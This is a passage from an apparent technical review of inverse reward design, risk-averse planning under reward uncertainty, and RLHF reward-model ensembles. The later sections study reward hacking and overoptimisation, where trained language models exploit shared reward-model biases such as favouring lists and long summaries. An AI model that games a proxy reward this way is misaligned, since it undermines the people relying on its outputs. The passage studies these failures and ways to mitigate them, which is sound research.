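The trash result is the most interesting because the cautious robot also got far more work done. Good demonstrations tended to involve being in the white area, but that wasn't their purpose. The average reward function gave being in the white area about as much weight as collecting trash, so the averaging robot had little reason to collect any. Many individual hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, so a robot that had to do well under those hypotheses couldn't earn its reward by sitting still there.

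The arm's untested region is more like the lava example, because the demonstrations carried no information about it and its weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the posterior. The averages in the table favour PG-BROIL, but the researchers used only three training runs per method, and the results varied widely. The standard deviation of the time at the target was about 60 steps for PG-BROIL and 70 for Bayesian REX, so only the difference in the untested region means much, and even that is uncertain. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while the five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. For Boxing and the trash task, the researchers reported results for the best b they had tried, which biases the comparison in PG-BROIL's favour.

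Training became unstable when b was close to zero. In the task with grey areas, the policy trained at b = 0 did worse than the one trained at b = 0.2 on both the average and the tail average, although b = 0 is supposed to maximise the tail average. The researchers suspect the cause is the weights, which change abruptly whenever a hypothesis crosses the threshold. They also tried the soft minimum, whose weights change smoothly, and got similar results.

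### How good does the posterior have to be?

A tail average depends on the part of the posterior that is hardest to estimate. With 20 equally weighted samples, the worst 5 percent is a single sample, so the tail average is the trajectory-wide worst case. With the 2,000 samples that Brown and colleagues used, it is the average of the worst 100. At the red ground, about 20 of those 100 would come from hypothesis 3. About one time in five, chance raises that number to 24 or more, the detour's score drops below zero, and the robot stays put. With 20,000 samples, this error occurs about 2 percent of the time.

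The benefit of risk-averse planning also depends on how accurate the inference method is. In the random grids of Bajgar and colleagues, planning for the worst tenth made almost no difference under the true reward when the posterior was accurate. With their own faster approximation, it lowered the score slightly, from 70.8 to 66.9. They also tested AVRIL, an older and badly overconfident approximation whose 90 percent intervals contained the true reward only 52 percent of the time. Maximising average reward under AVRIL's posterior scored −22.2, worse than acting at random, while maximising the tail average scored 36.7. This fits the argument that caution helps most when the probabilities are wrong, but it comes from one flawed method on one kind of grid.

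The same experiment shows a drawback of caution. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the best policy under the true reward did not avoid the others. Under the accurate posterior, that policy averaged −4.1 in its worst tenth, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy, so a tail-averse robot would reject the policy the designer wanted.

Caution can add little to the expected loss when the uncertainty is moderate. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) reports tests on a slippery grid, where the planner was uncertain about the environment instead of the reward. The expected loss was 10.27 when the planner used the posterior average and 10.23 at its most cautious tail setting. A worst-case method had a loss of 10.89 with a narrow set of possible models, and between 20.99 and 23.50 with wider sets.

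### Plans the robot later rejects

A robot that plans with a tail average may start a plan and then abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose it plans for the worst 10 percent, crossing red ground is worth +10 if the ground is ordinary and −10 if it is destructive, and there may be a sign at the edge.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Cross anyway | Turn back if there is a sign |
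|---|---|---|---|
| No sign, ordinary ground | 0.80 | +10 | +10 |
| Sign, ordinary ground | 0.16 | +10 | −5 |
| Sign, destructive ground | 0.04 | −10 | −5 |

The robot scores three plans before it leaves. "Cross anyway" scores (0.04 × (−10) + 0.06 × 10)/0.10 = +2, turning back at a sign scores −5, and staying at home scores 0. So the robot sets out, intending to cross even if it sees a sign. If it does see one, the probability of destructive ground rises to 20 percent. The worst 10 percent of the remaining possibilities is then all destructive, so crossing scores −10 and the robot turns back, which is the plan it rated worst at the start.

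The worst 10 percent means something different after the sign appears, because it then covers only 2 percent of the original probability. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares the resulting inconsistency to the better-known one of people who make resolutions and then give in to temptation. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) shows that limits on variance can cause similar reversals, and calls the resulting behaviour irrational. In a two-period example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021), a tail average fixed at the start underestimated the capital a trader needed by 6 percent.

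*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes two consistent alternatives. A *precommitted* robot keeps judging plans from its starting point. Its original worst 10 percent of cases all fell within the 20 percent that have a sign, so once it sees a sign, it averages over the worst half of those cases. Crossing still scores +2, so the robot crosses. Rigter and colleagues use a planning method that tracks this changing share as part of the robot's state. The designer may still worry about a robot that drives past a warning sign because it committed to its plan beforehand.

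A *nested* rule applies the tail average again at every step and accounts for the choices the robot would make later. The robot predicts that it would turn back at a sign, which gives setting out a score of −5, so it stays at home. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), every time-consistent measure has this step-by-step structure. The 2025 work on planning under a posterior often uses it. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also sets caution about the model separately from caution about chance outcomes, so a robot could be careful about its designer's wishes but less careful about chance events such as slipping on ice.

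Nesting makes the agent more pessimistic over long plans. In Wang and Zhou's version, the agent behaves as if a new hypothesis were drawn from the posterior at every step. A path over red and then blue ground therefore incurs the full tail penalty for each, even if hardly any hypothesis penalises both, much as it did with per-step minimisation. Wang and Zhou prove that the pessimism shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. Their result is for uncertain transitions, which an agent observes whenever it acts, so it doesn't apply to uncertainty about what a designer wants.

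## Variants that gather more evidence from the designer

The robot's posterior narrows only if the designer supplies more evidence, and one extra environment can be enough. In the small example with dirt and grass paths, candidates A and B stayed equally likely because neither path crossed lava. Suppose the designer writes a proxy for a second environment, where the direct path crosses lava and a detour avoids it. The direct path is worth 10 under A and −40 under B, and the detour is worth 6 under both. If the new proxy sends the robot along the detour, that proxy has a likelihood of 0.018 under A and almost 1 under B, so B becomes about 56 times as probable as A.

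Several later methods collect more evidence from designers. Most of them then plan with the average reward under the posterior, which removes the original method's caution even though the posterior may still be wide. The methods also differ in who has to anticipate unfamiliar hazards, such as lava.

### One proxy for each environment

Designers usually look for one reward function that works in all their training environments. They have to keep revising it, because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, avoids this by having designers write a separate proxy reward for each environment, then combining the proxies by multiplying their likelihoods. Their robot maximises average reward, which they acknowledge ignores the remaining uncertainty. They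 mention risk-averse planning as an alternative but didn't test it.

The researchers tested the method on people recruited online. Thirty participants used sliders to set reward weights for five grid environments, once for each environment separately and once for all five together. Each participant saw the path the robot should take, which the researchers had computed from a hidden reward function, and tried to reproduce it. Another 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, setting the weights separately took 51.4 percent less time on average and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments, measured by the intended reward. In the grid study, the average rating for speed and ease of use was 5.49 for setting the weights separately and 2.35 for setting them together.

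Ratner and colleagues tested whether the Bayesian inference alone could explain this improvement, without the separate proxies. They also treated the single joint proxy as evidence and planned with the resulting average. This reduced the joint method's regret in the grid study, but separate proxies still did significantly better, both there and with the robot arm.

In follow-up studies, the method's advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two kinds, the trade-off is trivial with either method, and with all five, the designer has to weigh them all at once, as in joint design. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. People took longer on environments where few reward functions produce the right path, but these environments led to lower regret, because a proxy that works there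 rules out more alternatives.

Participants in all these studies copied a path they had been shown, so we can't tell from the results how well people do when they decide for themselves what the robot should do. The researchers also chose the terrain, but a designer who had to choose it and forgot lava in one environment would probably forget it in the other four.

Multiplying likelihoods can also fail when two pieces of evidence conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A robot will be confident that she prefers toast if it learns from her words, or cake if it learns from her habits. At least one of these two models of Alice is wrong. Every hypothesis about her preferences has a tiny likelihood under one of them, and rescaling the products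 to add up to 1 can produce a meaningless posterior.

Their alternative, multitask inverse reward design, widens the posterior. The robot simulates a set of trajectories, some optimising one reward function and the rest optimising the other, and infers a reward function that would explain the whole set. It repeats this with different mixtures of the two. The researchers prove that a robot optimising any reward function from the resulting posterior earns at least as much intended reward as it would by optimising the worse of the two originals.

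This robot maximises average reward but is cautious about closing off options. It penalises each action by how much the action reduces what the robot could still achieve, averaged over the hypotheses. In a test kitchen, one reward function called for cake and the other for toast. Both recipes begin by turning flour into dough, so the right behaviour was to make the dough and then wait for more information. Compared with simpler ways of combining the two functions, multitask inverse reward design was least likely to let one override the other, though the robot occasionally did nothing at all.

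### Learning from second-best behaviour

A finished proxy reveals which behaviour the designer thinks is best in the training environment, but very little about how the designer ranks the others. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues illustrate this in *Active Inverse Reward Design* with a program that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In her training environment, her favourite is a nonstop flight for $7. Her first proxy penalises only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the program picks the $7 flight, and she stops revising. Her proxy contains no penalty for overnight flights, so the program later buys one that she would have paid to avoid. Inverse reward design can't prevent this, because it learns from her proxy only that the $7 flight was the best on offer.

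In the active version, Alice chooses between two reward functions, neither of which penalises layovers. One leads to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would book neither while the $7 flight is available, but her choice shows whether avoiding a night flight is worth $2 to her. She chooses the function that leads to the $8 flight, so the program learns to avoid overnight flights.

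Such comparisons can reveal far more than a single best choice. Suppose there are ten possible proxies and the designer never makes a mistake. Picking the best one has ten possible outcomes, while comparing them two at a time can reveal the complete ranking, which is one of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

Small questions also make the likelihood's rescaling constant cheap to compute, because the robot itself chooses the few proxies on offer.

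The robot picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | r*) ].

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. E averages over the robot's current posterior for the intended reward r*. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the designer will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew r*, which comes from the designer's inconsistency. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Alice minds overnight flights. She picks the $8 function 90 percent of the time if she minds them and 10 percent of the time if she doesn't. Her answer then gives the robot an average of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. If both functions led to flights that she liked equally, her answer would be a coin toss whatever her preferences,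 and the gain would be 1 − 1 = 0.

Mindermann and colleagues tried two kinds of question, in which the designer either picks the best of several complete reward functions or sets a few weights while the others stay fixed. They tested both in a flight-booking task with 100 flights and 20 features, and in a 10 by 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects that the robot should approach or avoid. A simulated designer answered 20 questions in each experiment, and the researchers measured regret in 100 new environments after each answer.

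In one comparison, the designer either chose among all 10,000 proxies at once or answered random questions about a few of them. The full choice gave lower regret at first, but the smaller questions gave lower regret after as few as five had been answered. Choosing questions by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random, and often identified the intended reward completely. The robot built each question by adding one reward function at a time, which worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions.

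The method also succeeded when the intended reward depended on products of features, even though the questions contained only weighted sums, but only if the robot's hypotheses included such products. A robot that wrongly assumed the reward was a weighted sum became confident but still had high regret in new environments, as one would expect when no hypothesis is close to the truth.

The robot plans with the average reward, so it isn't cautious, and its method of choosing questions would not necessarily suit a cautious planner. At the red ground, asking whether crossing is destructive would be worth 0.44 bits, and asking whether all movement is harmful would be worth only 0.08. An averaging robot should ask the first question, because its best route depends on the answer. But a worst-case robot that considers all three hypotheses usually gains nothing from that question. There is a 91 percent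 chance that the designer will say crossing isn't destructive, and the robot will still stay put because all movement might be harmful. If it asked the second question instead, it would take the detour 99 percent of the time.

If the training environment has no lava, asking the designer questions about that environment still can't resolve uncertainty about the reward for lava. Mindermann and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest designing new environments to address it.

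### Environments that expose mistakes

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) puts that suggestion into practice. Trial-and-error design sometimes uncovers a reward function's failures only after the product is in use. He and Dragan's system is meant to expose them during development. It treats every proxy so far as evidence, computes a posterior, and proposes the environment in which the designer's next proxy should be most informative. The system again chooses by information gain and doesn't search for failures directly. This can also expose failures, because the current proxy is often wrong in environments where plausible reward functions lead to different behaviour.

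The researchers tested the system on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward had six features, such as progress, control effort and distance from other vehicles. They compared the proposed environments with random ones and with the most crowded ones, which they expected to be hardest. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to significantly lower regret than either alternative. One of the most useful was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy, but the current reward function made the car crash there. The crowded environments tended to repeat difficulties that earlier proxies had resolved.

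Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards for the driving they preferred, over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew their intended rewards, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Reward functions designed using the proposed environments produced the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's behaviour in each new environment. Some of the proposed environments that they rated worst involved no violations. In several of these, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which a search for rule violations would not have found.

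The researchers evaluated plans using the average reward or the single most probable reward function, so this method isn't cautious either. It also depends on a simulator that can generate the situations the robot will face. He and Dragan warn that if the real environments are drastically different, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. A designer who notices a missing feature can add it later, and the system recomputes the posterior from all the earlier proxies. But the system can't propose a road that crosses lava if the simulator doesn't include lava.

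### Caution until the answers arrive

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a small study by Panagiotis Liampas, combines cautious planning with questions to the designer. The robot stores the environments it meets while in use. When it has collected a batch, it asks the designer to compare reward functions in each of those environments, updates its posterior and carries on with the next batch. If the robot meets lava, it relies on cautious planning to stay safe until it can ask the designer about it.

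The tests used a simulated designer and 12 by 12 grids with walls and goals. When all the questions concerned a single environment, as in the earlier active method, performance came close to the best possible after about 50 answers, but the robot never fully identified the intended reward. With batches, the robot identified it after 30 answers in the basic arrangement, after 15 with more batches, and after 10 with ten environments per batch. The designer has to answer each question separately for every environment. When Liampas asked for one answer per batch instead, the posterior did not converge on any reward function.

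Liampas tested variance penalties with coefficients of 1 and 100, and worst cases over 10 and 100 posterior samples, all applied to each cell separately. A coefficient of 1 gave the best combination of low regret and low variance and reached the optimal policy soonest. The right coefficient depends on the unit of reward, so this result doesn't show that 1 is best in general, but it suggests that mild caution can beat both strong caution and worst-case planning.

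The planner with a coefficient of 1 took consistently safer routes than one that maximised average reward, but at first it lost a lot of reward by doing so. This loss disappeared abruptly at about the point where the averaging planner also became optimal, when almost no uncertainty remained about the intended reward. By then there was hardly any variance across the hypotheses to penalise. Caution therefore sacrifices the most reward at the beginning, when it is also most likely to prevent a serious mistake.

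With a coefficient of 100, or the worst case over 100 samples, the robot tended to stay close to its starting point and ignore its goal. Liampas calls this *blindness to success* and cites Greenberg and colleagues (2022) on risk-averse planners that stay useful. Liampas also points out that an extreme variance penalty might lead a robot to choose a harmful action because its result was certain, while the results of every useful action were uncertain.

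The experiment closest to the lava problem introduced new features with each batch. The robot needed about 40 answers to perform optimally, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. While the robot was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's reward had almost half the variance of the averaging planner's.

### Asking only when caution blocks the way

Liampas's robot asks questions to reduce its uncertainty in general. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) propose a robot that asks only when it can't find a plan it considers safe. They assume that the designer wants the robot to reach some states and never enter others, and that the robot knows how the designer believes the environment works. The robot treats a state as possibly forbidden if no optimal policy for the proxy would visit it in the designer's version of the environment, and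 as a possible goal if every optimal policy would. It then looks for a plan that reaches all the possible goals and enters none of the possibly forbidden states. When no such plan exists, it asks about the states that prevent one.

This method plans very cautiously, but it can ask the designer a question when caution would leave it without a plan. The robot would take the detour around the red ground without asking if the detour used only permitted states, and it would ask about the red ground only if the detour were closed. In tests on five kinds of grid, it asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the layout, and even the largest grids took less than five minutes. Its plans never violated the designer's wishes. A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 of them on average, but the comparison is weak because that version skipped the posterior to save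 time and couldn't ask questions.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also object to the idea of a single intended reward that holds in every environment. In their example, a supervisor wants a robot to press whichever of two switches leads to a safe state, but the supervisor has mixed up the switches. Any reward that seems right to the supervisor makes the robot press the wrong one. But the example works only if the reward is for pressing a switch, because a reward for being in the safe state would be correct whichever switch leads there.

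### Unfamiliar terrain in human demonstrations

A designer can also show the robot what to do. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, apply the idea behind inverse reward design to demonstrations by a person driving a robot by remote control. Their method computes a posterior for the weight of each kind of terrain. If a weight is uncertain enough, the robot uses the lowest value allowed, and otherwise it uses the average. The reward function is fixed before the robot sets out, which reduces computing time while it drives.

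The researchers tested this in a simulated village. The driver kept almost entirely to asphalt, and the training area contained no mud. They compared maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with two versions of their own method, one using a nearly uniform prior and the other using a prior that encoded preferences between terrains. They ran each method five times on each of three test routes.

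| Method | Grass weight | Mud weight | Share of time in mud, routes 1 to 3 | Path length, routes 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | −0.26 | −0.69 | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
| Informed prior | −0.69 | −1.25 | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |
| Maximum entropy | −0.30 | 0 | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |

Mud never appeared in the maximum-entropy method's training data, so the method left the weight for mud at its starting value of zero and scored mud higher than grass. The Bayesian robots avoided mud completely on two of the three routes. On the second route, this made their path over 60 percent longer.

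The cautious rule never took effect in these experiments, so the robots' success is not evidence for risk-averse planning. The researchers set the threshold for using the lowest weight at an uncertainty of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. Both robots therefore used average weights. They avoided mud because the allowed values were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5, so untested terrain started with a negative weight. Ellis and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.95 would have given both grass and mud the lowest weight under the uniform prior. The robot would then have had no reason to prefer grass to mud.

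### Written instructions and reward code

Words can convey what environments and demonstrations leave out. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, treat what a person says as a proxy reward in language, and infer the intended reward from it much as inverse reward design does. Their example is mushroom picking. An *instruction* names a mushroom to pick, and a *description* gives the value of a feature, such as −2 for blue. The model assumes that a speaker who expects the listener to make H choices picks the utterance with the highest value of

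(1/H) × reward from the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from future choices.

With H = 1, only the present choice matters, so naming the best mushroom works best. As H grows, descriptions become better because they still apply when that mushroom isn't there. An experiment with people supported the model of the speaker, and the listener recovered their reward functions.

Sumers and colleagues point out that a speaker can mention hazards that aren't present, such as poisonous mushrooms. A designer could likewise warn a robot about lava without building an environment that contains it, though the designer would still have to think of lava. Their listener chooses mushrooms by their average reward under its posterior, so it isn't risk-averse. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) also infers rewards from what people say, for use in environments the speaker wasn't talking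 about.

Few direct extensions of inverse reward design date from 2025 or 2026, and related work mostly looks for a single better reward function. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the designer's proxy and ask whether a trajectory from that policy is better than one from a trusted reference policy. They learn a correction from the answers, add it to the proxy and repeat the process. The correction mostly lowers the reward of behaviour that people reject, on the theory that proxies usually go wrong by rewarding something too highly. On standard reward-hacking tests, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. The method can repair a proxy that works badly in training, whereas inverse reward design assumes that the proxy already works well there. But it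 produces a single reward function with no posterior, so a planner has no basis for deciding where to be careful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose to omit the posterior because people find it hard to supply a prior and learned priors may be brittle.

Work on language models has adopted parts of the idea. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as the proxy and the user's unstated intention as the true reward. The difference between them includes requirements the user never mentioned and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. *RDA* (2026) extends the reward design problem to written and video instructions, but it looks for the one reward function whose trained policy best fits the instruction. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures uncertainty in reward code that language models write, to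 improve the ambiguous parts before training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is closer to cautious planning because it trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, but it defines that set by how strongly a proxy correlates with the true reward, not by evidence about what a particular designer meant.

### Simulated designers and the problem of scale

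Most of the answers in these studies came from programs, except those from the online participants in the studies of separate proxies and of language, the 14 robotics experts, and the person who drove the robot around the village. A simulated designer usually makes exactly the kind of errors assumed in the inference. Mindermann and colleagues, for instance, used the same reliability, β = 0.5, to generate and interpret the answers. Booth and colleagues found that real designers share misunderstandings, so a robot that asks more questions may only become more confident in the same mistake. Liampas notes that people would find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights, and suggests showing them the behaviour it produces.

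The planning needed to compute the likelihood is a more immediate obstacle. In each round, He and Dragan's system solves a planning problem for every combination of a sampled reward function and a candidate environment, so 1,000 functions and 100 environments would require 100,000 plans. That is possible for a simple simulated car, but He and Dragan call a naive version, which trains a policy by reinforcement learning each time, intractable. Mindermann and colleagues use small environments and compute all the trajectories beforehand, so they don't need to plan during the questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues need a complete run of inverse reinforcement learning for every sample from their posterior, and they expect this to take too much computation in realistic environments.

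In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Immobile AI makes a move* (2021), Rohin Shah, a co-author of two of the variants above, wrote that a project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had tried to scale up the method and that it "proved challenging to get working". Armstrong's post was about an agent that learns a task while fixed in place and must then work out what its reward means once it can move. Adam Gleave replied that inverse reward design would suit this problem because it keeps an explicit distribution over reward functions, but that Bayesian learning from demonstrations or preferences would have the same advantage. Shah agreed, and added that he didn't think the centre had experience with deep neural network versions of those methods.

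## The same rules in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a learned reward model, has given the aggregation rules larger tests than any grid world. The human feedback usually consists of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

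1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)])).

An answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win 95 percent.

The developer then uses the scores to get better answers. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the scores to update the model itself, usually with an algorithm called PPO. At first, both the score and the quality of the answers rise. With more optimisation, the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*, a form of reward hacking.

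To make the system cautious, developers can use an ensemble of separately trained reward models, which stands in for the posterior.

### Comparisons instead of a written reward

Unlike inverse reward design, RLHF uses direct judgements of behaviour, so nobody has to model how designers write rewards. But the judgements cover only the kinds of answers people saw, just as Alice's proxy covered only terrain without lava.

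An ensemble is also a crude approximation of a posterior. Its members usually differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of some parameters and the order of the training data. Nobody states a prior, and every member gets equal weight. An ensemble of five will usually miss an improbable reward function that would score a plan badly, as a small sample of hypotheses does in the red-ground example.

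Rewards still have no natural zero, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between them. If one ensemble member scored every answer to a prompt far lower than the other members did, its score would always be the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by training each member to keep the sum of the two rewards in a pair close to zero.

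RLHF has a reference point, the original language model. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty of k times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/k), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the original model gives a strange answer a probability of 0.1 percent, and that answer scores five points more than the ordinary answer. Its probability rises to 13 percent at k = 1 and to 96 percent at k = 0.5.

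The KL penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, whether or not its reward is uncertain. A rare answer that every reward model correctly rates as excellent incurs the same penalty as an equally rare answer that only looks excellent. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore treat the penalty and better reward models as complementary.

### The first large tests

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter reward model so that the true reward would be known. This model labelled the comparisons and later graded the results. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, each with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels and used the ensembles to improve a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version with 25 percent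 of the labels flipped at random.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the minimum and mean-minus-variance rules never led to overoptimisation, but the average did when the labels were noisy. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules outperformed a single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and by up to about 75 percent with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. An ensemble of four reward models worked about as well as one of five, and an ensemble of three did worse. Most reasonable values of the variance coefficient gave similar results.

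These results are encouraging, but random label flips don't favour any particular kind of answer. Human annotators may consistently prefer long or confident-sounding answers, and all five reward models would learn that preference.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that a source document supports. They used human comparisons for the first two. They trained reward models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For each size, they pretrained five models and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

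The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary data. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit comparisons averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 26 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for models with shared pretraining.

The next table gives the share of prompts on which the selected answer beat an answer from the original model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble had five members with different pretraining. The cautious rule subtracted one standard deviation instead of a multiple of the variance.

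| Rule | Reddit summaries, 220 million | Reddit summaries, 3 billion | Assistant answers, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Using an ensemble mattered more than the choice of rule. The cautious rules slightly outperformed averaging only with small reward models on the Reddit task. Varying the pretraining also helped more than caution did. With the 3-billion-parameter models, averaging over members that shared their pretraining won 87.3 percent of the Reddit comparisons, and every rule won more than that when the members had different pretraining.

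Reinforcement learning again produced clearer failures. The next table shows the average reward from the larger model after training against the smallest reward models, with a stronger and a weaker KL penalty.

| Rule | Summaries, k = 0.03 | Summaries, k = 0.01 | Assistant, k = 0.05 | Assistant, k = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.46 | −1.78 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average | −0.34 | −0.82 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
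| Median | −0.32 | −0.87 | 1.66 | 1.17 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.25 | −0.96 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every row gets worse as the penalty weakens, and performance declines more under the cautious rule than under the average. Ensembles reduced the damage from overoptimisation, but subtracting the standard deviation didn't reduce it further where overoptimisation was worst. With the larger reward models and different pretraining, the average reward kept rising as the penalty weakened.

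The larger reward model may have rated the answers too highly, since it was trained on the same human comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the answers, they found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that the models had picked up in training. In the human data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. The ensemble didn't prevent these changes because all its members rewarded them.

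Suppose member i gives answer y the score

rᵢ(y) = r*(y) + b(y) + eᵢ(y),

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all members share, and eᵢ is an error of that member alone. In this invented example, a direct answer is worth 2 and a list is worth 1, but every member overrates lists by about 3 points.

| Answer | True reward | Five scores | Average | Minimum | Mean minus variance, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
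| Direct | 2 | 2.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.88 |
| List | 1 | 4.3, 3.7, 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.96 |

All three rules pick the list. So does any monotone rule that treats the members the same way for both answers, such as the soft minimum, percentiles or tail averages, because every member scores the list higher. Minimax regret fails too, because the direct answer has more regret under every member. Mean minus variance isn't monotone, so it could reject the list, but only if the members disagreed more about lists. Here they disagree less, so raising λ widens the list's lead. As in the colour-coded grid, where every hypothesis was wrong about lava, the rules fail because every member makes the same mistake.

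Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for averages. If developers draw n reward models independently from the same training process, average them and find the best policy for that average under a KL penalty, the policy's true reward approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√n. If the models' errors average out to zero, the limit is the true reward of the ideal policy. If the models share a bias, the limit is the true reward of the policy that is best for the biased reward, and adding more models does not remove the bias.

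The formula also shows why shared errors do more damage when the KL penalty is weaker. An error of b points multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(b/k). For the 3-point error above, that factor is about 20 at k = 1 and 400 at k = 0.5.

More varied ensemble members are the obvious remedy, but training them takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead had the members share more, attaching three small output layers to one reward model. In its tests, this performed about as well as three separate reward models. All of them used the same 1.3-billion-parameter base model, so the result doesn't show that either version would catch an error that comes from pretraining.

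Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining of ensemble members and still found shared errors. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers that resemble the training data but underestimate it for answers far from that data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Searching for a more pessimistic reward

A random seed finds a dissenting reward model only by luck. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for one deliberately. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to solve

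min over r of max over π of [ V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) ] + w · loss(r).

V_r(π) is the average reward that policy π earns under r, and π_ref is a reference policy, usually one trained to imitate the dataset. The loss measures how badly r predicts the human comparisons, and w is its weight. In each round, best-of-n sampling finds the answers the current reward model scores highest. Training then lowers their scores relative to the reference, as long as the model still predicts the comparisons well. The game resembles the one Syed and Schapire set up between an apprentice and an opponent who picks the reward.

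PET could correct some errors that every member of an ensemble shares. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected assistant answers, so a reward model that gives them no bonus should predict the comparisons about as well. PET's training pushes towards such a model, while models trained from five random seeds may all give lists a bonus. If annotators do favour longer summaries, though, the loss term will counteract the correction.

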